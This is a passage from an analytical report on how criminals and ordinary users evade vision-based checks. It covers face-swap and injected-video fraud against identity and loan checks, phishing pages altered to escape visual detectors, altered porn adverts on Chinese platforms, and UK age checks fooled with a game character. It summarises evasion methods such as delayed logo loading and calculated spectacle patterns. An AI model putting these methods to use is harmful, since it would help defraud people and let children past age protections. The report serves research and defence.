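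The third group was larger, and police arrested 22 people. They said that between September 2024 and April 2025 the group had merged its members' faces into the photographs on lost cards, opened accounts and applied for loans and credit cards. The South China Morning Post reports that more than HK$190 million (about $24 million) went through 18 accounts belonging to stooges. Fifteen of those arrested held such accounts. The Standard's *Police dismantle AI driven fraud syndicate arresting 22* gives the same outline.

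As with the Shanghai invoices, the large figure is not necessarily the amount stolen by deceiving face checks. It measures money that passed through the 18 accounts, and some of that money may have passed through more than one of them. The two later Hong Kong cases also overlap in period and method, so it isn't safe to add their totals without knowing whether they share any accounts.

### Taking over somebody's account

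A forged card with the fraudster's own photograph is of little use against an organisation that already has a picture of its customer, so the attacker has to present the customer's face. Brazilian police think attackers did this on gov.br, the platform Brazilians use to sign in to public services.

On 13 May 2025 the Federal Police launched Operation "Face Off". The company blog Brownpipe reports that police served five temporary arrest warrants and 16 search warrants, and that the suspects had gained full control of other people's accounts by simulating their facial features. A column in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2025) describes artificial faces that got past the system's liveness detection by blinking, smiling and turning when prompted. The fraudsters collected money due to the real beneficiaries. They also used Meu INSS, the social security agency's app, to take out loans in the victims'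 names, to be repaid from the victims' benefits.

According to the column, people with the right tools can fool even large and supposedly secure systems, which follows if the police are right. But the description of the method comes from a company's blog and a newspaper column, written while police were still serving warrants, so it deserves less weight than the Shanghai suspect's own explanation. The column also mentions "DeGenerative AI", an October 2024 police operation in Brasília against a gang that specialised in breaking into bank accounts.

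The OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) describes a case in Nanjing in which a man bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to get into 23 victims' accounts on a financial platform. He stole 15,996 yuan, about $2,200, and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison. The summary is machine-written, so its details need confirmation. He took an average of less than 700 yuan from each account. Either the accounts held little, the platform's other controls kept him from taking more, or somebody stopped him early. His sentence may reflect the amount of personal data he bought more than the money he stole.

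Courts have also convicted suppliers. BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* reports prison sentences and fines in Guangzhou for people who sold personal information and used AI to help customers make fake videos for face checks. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026), another machine-written summary, describes a police operation in Qingdao against a network that made more than 50,000 moving face videos for registering fake accounts. That figure counts the videos made. One customer may have tried several to get past a single app's face check, and some may never have been used.

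### The cases compared

| Case | Check attacked | False image | Reported result | Legal stage when reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, from 2018 | Government tax platform | Animated photographs of victims, injected through a modified phone | False invoices with a face value of 500 million yuan | Two people jailed |
| California, 2020–21 | ID.me's check for unemployment benefit | Fake licences with the fraudster's own photograph, plus a matching selfie | At least $3.4 million lost | Prison sentence, which also covers a second fraud |
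| Hong Kong, 2022–23 | Online loan applications | Face swap matching stolen identity cards | Four loans worth HK$200,000 | Six arrests |
| Hong Kong, April 2025 | Opening of bank accounts | Identity card photographs merged or replaced | 30 accounts from 44 applications | Eight arrests |
| Hong Kong, 2024–25 | Accounts, loans and credit cards | Merged photographs on lost identity cards | More than HK$190 million moved | 22 arrests |
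| Brazil, 2025 | gov.br accounts | Artificial faces that followed prompts | Benefits and loans taken | Five temporary arrest warrants |
| Nanjing, reported 2025 | Financial platform | Face swap | 15,996 yuan from 23 accounts | Prison sentence |
| Murcia, 2026 | Video calls of a certificate company | Live face swap and a forged identity card | 38 attempts, successes undisclosed | One arrest |

The fraudsters in these cases imitated a face or forged the document that the face had to match. Investigators did not describe a gradient-based attack in any of them. The fraudsters probably had no reason to use one, since a system that checks for one person's face will accept a good enough picture of it. The cases are only weak evidence that criminals never use such attacks, because police could miss a calculated pattern that people can't see.

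As the last column shows, courts in Shanghai, California and Nanjing have reached verdicts. For the other five cases, the table gives what police alleged when they announced arrests or warrants, and a defence lawyer might dispute the number of attempts, the use of AI or the identity of the person behind the mask. Both 2026 cases, Murcia and Qingdao, were at the police stage when reported.

Even a conviction establishes only what the offence requires. The Shanghai pair were guilty of infringing personal information. Jaklitsch's cases involved wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, and in announcing his sentence the Justice Department mentioned neither a wig nor a selfie, only "false information" that he gave to ID.me. The Murcia suspect is accused of forging official documents. A court can decide all of these cases without asking what score the face model produced or whether a person overruled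 it.

These frauds are hard to count because no country mentioned here prosecuted them under an offence of deceiving a face check. They are recorded instead as identity theft, forgery and data crimes. Yuan reports that Hongkou's prosecutors charged 80 people in 38 personal information cases from 2019 onwards and regarded breaking face recognition as a new type among them. A search of the district's records by offence would therefore group the tax case with cases against people who sold phone numbers.

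### What investigators can and cannot see

Police evidence is most useful for showing intent. Coloured lamps arranged around a forged identity card have no innocent explanation, and neither does a phone modified so that its camera doesn't start. Investigators can also trace money and phone lines, which the operator of a face check usually can't.

Police and court records can often show that a fraud succeeded, since a bank account exists or a benefit card arrived in the post. Showing which check failed takes more evidence. California paid out because it accepted forged licences, while the Shanghai platform accepted a false video. A list of successful frauds against face checks would count both cases the same way, and an organisation relying on it might buy a better liveness detector when it needed access to licence records.

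Success rates calculated from the police figures can't be used as the chance of passing a face check in general. On the early count, 68 of Jaklitsch's 78 claims succeeded, or 87%. The Hong Kong group of April 2025 succeeded in 30 of 44 attempts, or 68%, and the group of 2023 obtained about 4% of the loans it applied for. Fraudsters return to whichever bank let them in, so attempts are concentrated where the check is weakest. Investigators also count only what they can trace, and an account that exists is easier to trace than an application that a bank rejected and deleted.

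Police are also more likely to catch people who try often. If each attempt independently carries the one-in-a-thousand chance of arrest invented earlier, the chance of being caught rises from 0.1% for one attempt to 3.7% over 38, as in Murcia, and about 16% over 180, as in California. A thousand people who each deceived a face check once would yield about one arrest, while ten people with 180 attempts each would yield one or two. The prolific fraudsters in the case files may therefore be unlike the usual attacker.

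Repetition played a part in every case where the sources explain how the fraud came to light. The Spanish company reported a run of requests, ID.me's staff investigated a suspicious pattern, and the Shanghai invoices had become a very large case of their own. A careful person who opens a single account with a merged photograph and repays the first loan on time would leave none of these traces, and the bank might write off a later debt as an ordinary default. Police records can't show how many such cases there are. Jaklitsch's known claims grew from 78 to 180, which suggests that the count can fall well short even for a man already under investigation.

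Failed attempts are mostly missing from police and court records too. Krebs on Security (2021) reported in February that ID.me had more than 36 million users and was adding about 77,000 a day. When something about an application looked wrong, the company could demand a recorded live video chat, which led to what the site called "some fairly amusing attempts" to get around it. An applicant who fails at that point can end the call, and unless the company passes the recording to the police, the only record of the attempt is in the company's own files.

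## Measurements of images altered to escape online detectors

Companies that screen web pages and uploaded pictures keep records of doubtful cases that never reach the police, and researchers can also collect altered images from the internet. These collections contain thousands of attempts to escape detection, most by people who will never be named in court. They are the best available evidence on how people alter images to escape detectors and whether anyone outside research uses gradient-based attacks.

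Most of the collections consist of phishing pages. Many phishing detectors analyse a page's address and code, but some newer ones analyse a screenshot of the page, which makes them vision systems.

### How a visual phishing detector works

A phisher who wants PayPal passwords can copy the look of PayPal's page but cannot host the copy at PayPal's web address. Visual detectors look for that mismatch. Yuan, Rado and colleagues (2026) describe the usual steps in *I can't recognize (yet)*. The software loads the page, takes a screenshot, and uses a model to find the logo and compare it with a reference list of logos from brands that phishers often imitate. If the best similarity score is above a threshold, the software checks whether the page's address belongs to the matched brand and raises an alarm if it doesn't. A copy of PayPal's login page at paypa1.org, with the digit 1 in place of the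 letter l, would fail this check.

If the logo matches nothing on the list, the detector treats the page as harmless. This default is hard to avoid, because most web pages belong to no listed brand and brands keep changing their designs. But it means a phisher only has to lower the match score below the threshold, like a person avoiding face recognition. The main limit is that the page still has to convince a human visitor.

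In practice a company may use two confidence thresholds. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe a detector used by a large security company that they call Sigma. It marks a page as phishing if the model is highly confident that the page imitates a brand, and as harmless if confidence is low. Pages in between go into a queue for staff to inspect, but users can open them in the meantime. Staff time is limited and false alarms annoy customers, so the company does not block a page merely because the model is unsure.

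### The pages a commercial detector was unsure about

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, including staff from Meta and Norton's research group, first searched the AI Incident Database for attacks that used adversarial examples and found none. They then asked a well-known cybersecurity company for data from its working phishing detector, and studied phishing pages that the detector could not classify with confidence. Specialists had to sort about 9,000 of these pages by hand in July 2022 alone.

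The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a poster, Apruzzese's team attributes most of the failures to "natural" changes that the developers could not have predicted. Such failures are weak evidence of evasion, because a phisher who copies a bank's newly redesigned login page may confuse a detector without knowing the detector exists.

The team then examined a small subset of the remaining pages and published screenshots of 100 "evasive" ones. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) report in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* that the phishers had used tricks such as blurring logos and adding patterns to the background. Apruzzese and colleagues remark that such techniques are decades old, and they found no sign that anyone had computed a gradient to alter the pages.

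The paper's title claims more than these data support. If 3% of the pages had contained a gradient-based attack, a random sample of 100 would still have included none about one time in 20. A person looking at screenshots is also unlikely to notice a change designed to be invisible. The researchers acknowledge this limit in their slides, where they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The evidence supports the narrower claim that some phishers made simple changes and that such changes were enough to make a commercial detector uncertain.

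Facebook's spam detector, another case in the same work, helps to explain why phishers might not bother with gradient-based attacks. The detector has four layers. The first layers block attacks made in bulk, including attempts to learn about the system by sending it many variants, and only a few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system also delays its response, so a spammer may not know which action triggered it. An attacker trying to compute an adversarial example by trial and error therefore gets little useful feedback.

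The other case is a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing and detectors. The contest rewarded saving queries, whereas a criminal may care more about saving time. Still, it shows that skilled people can defeat a detector without a gradient-based attack, as expected from the earlier reasoning about cost.

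A phisher who makes simple changes to a page to get past detection software, such as blurring a logo, may lose some of the people who reach it. Yuan, Hao and colleagues showed 235 people real altered pages from the set of 100, and showed another 235 people ordinary phishing pages. Participants, who knew that the study was about phishing, recognised the altered pages more often than the ordinary ones. The loss varies a great deal from page to page. Draganovic and colleagues gave 126 people a questionnaire that did not mention phishing and found that most of them spotted the clumsier pages from Sigma's queue, while a few well-made pages fooled almost everyone.

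### Half a million pages and seven research models

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) assembled a far larger collection for *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They began with 15.7 million addresses that security vendors, banks and internet providers had reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group between July 2021 and July 2023. Their software opened 6.1 million of the pages. They grouped similar screenshots, kept the groups with more than 20 screenshots, labelled them by hand and took at most 1,000 pages from each, which left 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands.

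They then tested seven detectors from the research literature, after retraining them all to recognise the same brands. One was so expensive to run that they tested it on only 4,190 of the pages. Most of the detectors did much worse than in the papers that introduced them.

PhishZoo, an older detector that searches the screenshot for known logos, flagged 78.25% of the phishing pages and 93.2% of the legitimate ones, or about 2,330 of the 2,500 legitimate pages in the test. It was therefore more likely to flag a legitimate page than a phishing page. A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, because a program that flagged every page would catch 100% of phishing.

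Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 of the detectors' failures by hand. On some pages the phishers had left out the logo, so a detector that starts from the logo had nothing to compare. Other pages had logos in different colours, and one phisher had written "facebook" in capitals and in another font. Some pages lacked the login form that a detector may expect, and some had logos that the models confused with those of harmless sites. These alterations closely resemble those in the 100 pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined, where phishers had also stretched logos and restyled company names.

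The paper presents these as ways attackers evade detectors, but a missed page doesn't prove that the phisher was trying to evade detection. The phishers had never encountered these seven retrained models. They may have altered the logo to get past a commercial detector that works in a similar way, or they may have copied the page badly. About 31% of the pages (139,159) imitated brands that the models had not learned. A detector with a fixed list of logos can miss such a page even if the phisher copied the logo perfectly.

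The sampling also makes it impossible to tell from the collection how often phishers use each trick. A campaign that produced 50,000 identical pages counts as at most 1,000, and a page that a phisher made for a handful of victims probably fell into a group too small to keep. If any phishers calculate alterations for individual targets, their pages would be among the most likely to be missing.

In a separate experiment, Ji and colleagues made their own alterations to logos from 110 popular websites. Some were visible changes, such as a new colour or position, and others were gradient-based. Both kinds seriously weakened the detectors that rely on logos. Adversarial examples computed against one model also tended to work against others, so a phisher might not need a copy of the detector he wanted to defeat.

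### Attacks on Chrome and on the timing of the screenshot

Google's Chrome browser runs its phishing detector on the user's own computer, so an attacker can get a copy of the model by installing the browser. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023) used this access to attack Chrome's image classifier. Google had added that classifier to two older checks: a list of known bad addresses and a classifier that examines the page's address, code and words.

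The image classifier shrinks a screenshot of the page to 48 by 48 pixels, enlarges it again and passes it to a neural network, which does not need a list of logos. The network gives one score for "harmless" and 18 for different types of phishing. Miao and colleagues suspect that each type corresponds to a popular target such as Amazon or Netflix. They extracted the network, rebuilt it so that they could compute gradients, and used it to alter 135 real phishing pages that the classifier had caught. All 135 then passed, and the changes were hard for an ordinary user to see.

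The phishing pages in this test were real, but the researchers altered them themselves, so the study is an exercise. It shows that gradient-based attacks can work on models outside the laboratory. Whether a phisher would gain from such an attack depends on how many unaltered pages the classifier already misses, which the test can't show because it started with pages the classifier had caught. Two simple defences allowed the classifier to catch most of the altered pages again.

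Yuan, Rado and colleagues found that a web page can evade visual detectors by displaying its logo late, which requires no knowledge of the model. The detector's screenshot then contains only part of the logo, and the detector treats the page as harmless. Of the 24 papers on visual detectors that they reviewed, only three reported how long the detector waits before taking the screenshot. The wait was about two seconds, while an average web page takes 7.2 seconds to load.

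The team made 880 altered versions of recent phishing pages, in which the logo appeared gradually. When only a quarter of the logo was visible, two leading research detectors, PhishIntention and Phishpedia, caught none of the pages, and a third, PhishLLM, caught 30%. The team had chosen pages that PhishIntention caught in their original form, so its starting rate of 100% does not measure its normal performance. In a study with 247 people, participants trusted 70% of the altered pages.

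The researchers also devised these slow-loading logos themselves. However, researchers who had worked with a security company in an earlier study told the team that the company has trouble with pages that haven't finished loading, which happens even without an attacker. Deliberate delays would be hard to distinguish from overloaded servers in a detector's records, because both can produce the same incomplete screenshot.

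### Advertising pictures on Chinese social media

Sellers of banned goods and services face a different kind of detector, one that classifies pictures by what they show. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied sexual pictures that advertisers had altered and posted on the Chinese forum site Baidu Tieba and the Chinese microblogging site Sina Weibo. Both sites prohibit such pictures. Advertisers use them to draw attention to pornography, gambling, counterfeit products or unlicensed medicines, and add a web link, chat name or QR code so that customers can contact them.

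Between March and July 2018, the researchers' software repeatedly visited the newest posts on 63 busy Tieba forums to copy pictures before moderators deleted them. In July and August, it collected pictures from comments on Weibo accounts with more than 10,000 followers. It collected 4,042,698 images in total.

To find the altered advertisements, the researchers kept images that contained text or a QR code, cut out each person in the picture and ran their own model on the cut-outs. They reasoned that an advertiser can't hide everything, because the picture still has to appeal to customers. They then ran the suspicious images through four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept those that at least one missed.

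This left 4,353 images, about one in every 930 collected. Of these, 35.6% evaded all four detectors. Yahoo's detector caught the most, 39.7%. These rates understate how well the detectors work on pornography in general, because the researchers had excluded every image that all four caught.

| Alteration | Images | Share of the 4,353 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 1,517 | 34.8% |
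| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 829 | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 160 | 3.7% |
| An added texture, such as brick | 132 | 3.0% |
| Transparency and overlaid pictures | 46 | 1.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because advertisers combined methods, and 816 images had at least three. Anybody with a photo editor could make these changes, and a viewer can see them. The researchers also applied five of the methods to 250 unaltered pornographic pictures. With suitable settings, the changes made Google's and Yahoo's detectors miss many more of them. This is better evidence that alterations cause missed detections than the phishing collections offer, because nobody knows whether the detector would have caught the original phishing pages.

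Intent is also clearer in these advertisements than in badly copied logos, which may be accidental. An advertiser has little innocent reason to cover his own advertisement with specks or a brick pattern. Some advertisers also disguised their contact details with slang and emojis, apparently to evade software that reads text.

The count is less certain because the researchers' tool wrongly flagged 21 of 250 ordinary pictures from the two platforms in a test. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 340,000 of the four million images. The count may contain fewer errors than this if the test pictures were unusually difficult, or if people removed false alarms afterwards, which would fit the paper's description of the images as "confirmed". The tool also missed 38 of 250 altered advertisements, mostly because it failed to find the text on them.

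The figure of one in 930 does not apply to social media as a whole either. The researchers searched busy places that advertisers favour, which raises the figure, but moderators had probably deleted some pictures before the software could collect them, which lowers it. A few advertisers also account for much of the collection. A single campaign for mobile sex apps used 1,325 of the images, and 251 accounts posted one picture 4,171 times. If that campaign's designer preferred to use noise, the table partly reflects that preference.

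Yuan, Tang and colleagues also searched for the kind of adversarial examples that researchers make. They looked for pictures that seemed unaltered but had escaped all four detectors, and found none. This was a better method than looking for strange patterns by eye, because a clear pornographic picture that four detectors miss is suspicious in itself. It could still miss a picture that an advertiser had altered with a change calculated to fool one detector, because the other three might have caught it.

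Newer work on social platforms provides less evidence about evasion. Guo, Utkarsh and colleagues (2024) built a tool that recognises pictures advertising unsafe games made by players. They report 94% accuracy in *Moderating Illicit Online Image Promotion for Unsafe User Generated Content Games*, but this figure does not measure how many advertisers altered a picture to escape a filter.

### Altered images that nobody catches

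The phishing pages and the Chinese advertisements come from different years, countries and trades, but the people behind them made similar changes. They blurred or recoloured the picture, or hid or removed the part that the detector needed. Simple alterations are therefore unlikely to be a peculiarity of one company's data. The collections are weaker evidence that gradient-based attacks are rare, because successful attacks are the most likely to be missing from them.

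An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose phishers put up 1,000 pages with simple alterations and 100 with gradient-based ones, and a company sorts them as Sigma does. Of the simple pages, 500 trigger the alarm, 300 go into the queue for staff and 200 pass as harmless. The gradient-based attack works better, so only five of its pages trigger the alarm, five go into the queue and 90 pass. A researcher who studies the queue finds five gradient-based pages among 305, or 1.6%. Among the 290 pages that passed, which nobody examines, the share is 31%. The real numbers could be quite different, and it could be that no gradient-based pages pass at all, but a study of the queue would not show how many do.

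Reports from the public fill part of this gap. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, studied messages that had passed every security check at five companies over ten months and that recipients had reported. Such a collection includes only messages that the software missed and a person noticed, so it would leave out pages like those that fooled nearly all of Draganovic's participants.

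Attackers' habits may also have changed since this evidence was collected, because writing a program that computes gradients now takes less skill. The advertisements date from 2018, and the larger phishing collection ends in July 2023.

A company could get a better estimate by checking a random sample of the pages its detector had passed as harmless, but this would take a lot of work. If one such page in 1,000 were phishing, staff would have to examine about 100,000 pages to find 100 phishing pages, then work out which of those someone had altered on purpose.

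## Reports of evasion in everyday use, on the road and in war

A teenager who gets past an age check with a picture of somebody else rarely interests the police and leaves no altered file on the web for researchers to collect. Such evasion comes to light mostly because people boast about it online, admit it in surveys or show a journalist how it works. Their accounts are good evidence that people try to evade these systems, and of how crude their methods are. But someone who says a trick worked has usually seen only the outcome. The vision model may have misread the picture, something may have blocked the camera and left the model nothing to read, or the model may have read the scene correctly and a rule elsewhere in the software produced the outcome.

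### How a camera checks age

Many recent reports of evasion come from the UK. Since 25 July 2025 the Online Safety Act has required social networks and similar services that allow pornography, or content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children away from it. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, counted more than 69 million completed checks at 32 services between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months (*Report on the use of age assurance*, 2026). Of those services, 29 offered facial age estimation, in which a model estimates a person's age from a selfie or short video and software compares the estimate with a threshold.

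Unlike face verification, an age check does not compare the face with a claimed identity, so any face that looks old enough will pass. Some services set the threshold above the legal age, at what Ofcom calls a challenge age, most commonly 21. With a threshold of 21, someone the model estimates to be 19 must prove their age another way, such as with an identity document. A 17-year-old passes on their face alone only if the model overestimates their age by at least four years.

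### The game character who passed as an adult

On the day the rules took effect, an X user named Dany Sterkhov posted that he had passed the chat app Discord's age check using the hero of the video game *Death Stranding*. Journalists at a games magazine tried it within hours, and PC Gamer's *Brits can get around Discord's age verification* reports that it took about thirty seconds. The check, which the company k-ID runs for Discord, asked the user to open and close their mouth. The game lets players change the character's expression, so they could make him do this. PC Gamer thought the request would stop someone from using a still picture, such as a magazine cover.

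Tom Warren of The Verge repeated the test by pointing his phone at his monitor, which makes the test a presentation attack. According to Gizmodo's *‘Death Stranding’ Is Helping UK Users Bypass Age Verification Laws*, he also got past Reddit's check, which Persona runs, but failed at the social network Bluesky, which uses Yoti. His results suggest that the weakness lay in particular products and not in every face-based age check, but one journalist's attempts are too few to rank three suppliers, and the services may have chosen different settings. Discord and Reddit did not immediately respond to Gizmodo's request for comment.

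The failure was in liveness detection, which accepted a face on a screen as a person in the room. The age model may have made no mistake, since the character, played by the actor Norman Reedus, looks like a grown man. The magazine's staff were all 18 or older, so the check correctly classed its user as an adult, but it did so by assessing the character's face. It would have let a child in for the same reason, even with a more accurate age model.

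Similar claims followed about other services. 404 Media's *Free Tool Says it Can Bypass Discord's Age Verification Check* describes a program that appeared in February 2026, after Discord announced that it would give users worldwide a restricted teenage account by default. Instead of scanning their own face, users of the program control a computer-generated man in their web browser. The creator claims that it works. 404 Media had earlier reported children's claims that they were passing the age check in the virtual reality game *Gorilla Tag*, which also uses k-ID, with photographs of Donald Trump and of a character from the game *Half-Life*. If the children were right, still pictures sometimes worked too, contrary to PC Gamer's guess.

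Some of the people who use such tricks are adults who don't want their face scanned. *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026), from the American digital rights group EFF, argues that users who decline the scan may have to accept a restricted version of a service with more than 200 million monthly users. PC Gamer called the game character a good way to keep one's real face out of the system. A count of deceived age checks would therefore include adults as well as children.

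### A moustache drawn with an eyebrow pencil

In the most widely repeated story, a mother said she had caught her 12-year-old son drawing a moustache on his face with an eyebrow pencil, and that an age check then put his age at 15. Euronews (2026) reported the story and commented that the trick had worked.

The story comes from Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a study by a British charity that combined a survey with seven focus groups. Another 12-year-old boy in the groups said that the game platform Roblox had also estimated his age as 15, and he mentioned no disguise, so the moustache may have made no difference. Testing this would require scanning the same boy several times with and without it. Internet Matters says that participants reported drawn facial hair working in several instances, but the groups contained only 23 children and 21 parents, some of whom were repeating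 what they had heard.

The Age Verification Providers Association, which represents companies that sell age checks, made a similar point. Its *Response to Internet Matters report* says that Internet Matters, the charity, had confirmed that facial hair came up only in the focus groups, not in the survey. The association also argues that a drawn moustache should not defeat credible liveness detection. This argument is less convincing, because a boy with a drawn moustache is still a live person and a liveness check should accept him.

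A challenge age is a better defence against make-up. If a disguise adds three years to the model's estimate, a 16-year-old is estimated to be 19 and passes a threshold of 18 but not one of 21. A 12-year-old is estimated to be 15 and fails both. A challenge age is useless against the game character, because he looks far older than 21, so the service has to detect the screen instead.

Of the 29 services Ofcom examined that used facial age estimation, 25 said they used liveness detection, two more took video selfies, which Ofcom regards as a form of it, and the other two were considering it. Fewer, just under two-thirds, applied a challenge age. Liveness detection is no guarantee either, since Discord's request to open and close the mouth was intended as a liveness check. Ofcom found that few services could show they had tested their checks systematically under real conditions.

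### How many children deceive the camera

Internet Matters surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 in September and October 2025, and 32% said they had got around an age restriction in the previous two months. Most of the methods they named do not involve a vision system.

| Method | Share of all children | Does it deceive a vision system? |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a false birth date | 13% | No |
| Using someone else's login | 9% | No |
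| Using someone else's device | 8% | No |
| Using a virtual private network (VPN), which can hide the user's country | 7% | No |
| Using someone else's identity document | 6% | Only if the service compares it with a selfie |
| Using a random photograph on a facial age check | 3% | Yes |

The 3% in the last row is a share of all the children, many of whom had never faced such a check. Of the full sample, 53% said that a service had asked them to verify their age, and 37% of those had used facial age recognition, which comes to about 20% of the sample. If all the children who used a random photograph belong to that group, they make up about 15% of it, though rounding alone could put the figure anywhere from 13% to 18%. The answers also don't show whether every photograph passed. Still, among children who have used facial age recognition, trying to deceive it may be several times as common as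 the 3% suggests.

Other research gives lower numbers. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks* reports an Ofcom study in which 5% of children said they had bypassed an age gate and 16% believed they could. In the Internet Matters survey, 46% thought age checks were easy to bypass. Part of the gap probably comes from what each survey counted, because a child who typed a false birth date may not think of that as bypassing anything. Children may also not have wanted to admit to it with a parent nearby, since Internet Matters had a parent answer first and then pass the questionnaire to the child. However, 17% of the parents said they had actively helped their child past a check.

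Ofcom concludes that circumvention "appears low" but warns that children may under-report it. Usage records avoid that problem. In December 2025, around one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds spent time on dating services that were supposed to keep them out, according to a panel whose devices record the apps they use. Ofcom inferred that the checks had made little difference to older teenagers, and dating services have since begun to add challenge ages and liveness detection. The panel data don't show how the teenagers got in. They could have deceived a camera, or borrowed a document or an older friend's account.

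A child looking for pornography may not need to evade an age check, since almost half of the pornography services that children visited in another Ofcom study had none.

### What the services record

The services' own statistics are of little help in counting successful deceptions, because a user who fools the software is recorded as an adult. At the services Ofcom examined, facial age estimation judged 58% of users to be 18 or over, and that figure includes anyone who passed by using a game character's face.

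A service could look for such cases by keeping the pictures and having staff examine a sample, as a phishing detector's operator could do with pages that its software had passed. But k-ID says that it does not permanently store video selfies once it has confirmed a user's age. This protects users if the company suffers a data breach, but it also prevents anyone from later finding the game characters. Most services told Ofcom that they do not routinely repeat the check for the same user, so an attacker on those services needs to succeed only once.

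Several services told Ofcom that they limit repeated attempts, which makes trial and error harder. Three mentioned a maximum number of retries, one mentioned a waiting period, and 11 said they withdrew a method after repeated failures. A 12-year-old girl told Internet Matters that when she broadcasts live on TikTok, the software detects that she is under 18 and bans her for ten minutes, after which she can go live again. If she is right, the vision model correctly detects that she is underage every time, but the ban is too short to stop her.

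Ofcom has also fined an operator more than £1 million for an age check that was too weak, according to Biometric Update's *Age verification without liveness nets Belize porn site operator £1M Ofcom fine*. The company, AVS, ran pornographic websites without liveness detection and let users prove their age by uploading a photograph of an adult. *Lessons in online safety*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, says that Ofcom found this too easy for children to get around. A regulator can reach that finding from the design of the check alone, so the fine does not establish how many children had used somebody else's picture.

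Ofcom accepts in its summary of findings, *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026), that no single method eliminates circumvention, and it asks app stores, operating systems and device makers to add protections of their own. The government plans to bar under-16s from social media in 2027, which will give many more children a reason to try to get around age checks. Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) covers checks at that lower age, where some alternatives to a face scan are unavailable. Credit card checks, for instance, do not work for 16- and 17-year-olds.

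### Cones, number plates and tyres

On the road, people can also disrupt a vision system without making it misread anything. If someone puts a traffic cone on the bonnet of a driverless taxi and the taxi stays still, the model has probably recognised the cone, and other software has applied a sensible rule against driving into cones. A better model would not get the taxi moving. The operator would have to change the rule, perhaps by letting remote staff confirm that the road is clear, but a careless change could send a car into real roadworks.

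The difference between blocking a camera and deceiving the system affects any estimate of how many drivers cheat with their number plates. Imagine that a toll road's cameras photograph 100,000 cars a day and cannot read the plates of 1,000. Some of those drivers have covered their plates, but others have driven through mud or fitted a bicycle rack, so counting all 1,000 as cheats would include innocent drivers. If another 200 drivers carry copies of other people's plates, the count would miss them all, because the cameras read those plates correctly and the toll company bills the wrong person, who may not complain.

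Some cars have a camera in the cabin that checks whether the driver is watching the road. Covering the lens gains the driver nothing if the carmaker's software responds by sounding an alarm and slowing the car. If the software lets the car carry on as before, the fault is in that rule, not in the vision model. Holding a picture of an attentive face in front of the lens, by contrast, works only if the model classifies it as an attentive driver.

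In war it can be hard to tell whether anyone was trying to deceive a vision system. Old tyres laid across the wings of a parked bomber might break up the outline that recognition software in a missile or drone looks for. They might also be there to shield the wings from fragments and small bombs, or to change how the aircraft appears to a heat-sensing camera. A satellite photograph shows the tyres but not why the crew put them there, and the crew may have had more than one reason. A military official who says that tyres can confuse recognition software may know this from tests, but is describing only what is possible. To show that the tyres had saved an aircraft, an investigator would need to know that the weapon used image recognition and what its software detected, and armed forces have good reason to keep both secret.

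## Tests of face recognition products

Tests can measure how well an attack works because testers record what the camera captured, repeat the attempt and count the failures. A teenager who fools an age check at home sees only that the app let them in. Test results apply to a product only if the tester attacked something similar, and several of the best-known results come from models that no company sells.

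### Patterns calculated against a face model

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) describes printed spectacle frames whose pattern made a face recognition model mistake the wearer for somebody else. The gradient-based attack required full knowledge of the model's internal settings. The paper's first three authors wore the frames in the tests. Frames designed only to make the model misidentify the wearer worked at least 80% of the time. Impersonating a chosen person was less predictable. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich 87.87% of the time, while another passed as the actor Clive Owen only 16.13% of the time.

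The percentages above come from models that Sharif and colleagues trained themselves by adapting a published network. One model could recognise ten people and the other 143, and both included the wearers. Each model picked the likeliest name from its list. A bank's face check doesn't work that way, so the 2016 success rates don't apply to it. Sharif and colleagues also managed an impersonation against a commercial system without knowing its internals.

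The frames do have one advantage against products that use liveness detection. The wearer is a live person, so there is no obvious reason for the check to reject the wearer, just as there was none for it to reject the boy with the drawn moustache.

MITRE's red team attacked a commercial face identification service, according to PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, which reproduces MITRE's record. The team had a valid account and could submit pictures as a customer would. It calculated a visual pattern on a substitute model, then used a physical version of the pattern to make the real service give a specific wrong answer the team had chosen. To make the pattern work in front of a camera, the team used expectation over transformation, which optimises the pattern for many simulated views instead of one fixed picture.

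This is direct evidence that a calculated pattern can work on a commercial service when the attacker has no copy of the model. The record labels the attack an exercise, and PromptRiskDB gives neither the number of attempts nor a success rate, so the attack may have worked once in five attempts or once in 5,000. The team could also use its account to study the service's answers beforehand, which a shoplifter walking past a shop's camera cannot do.

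### A photograph under coloured light

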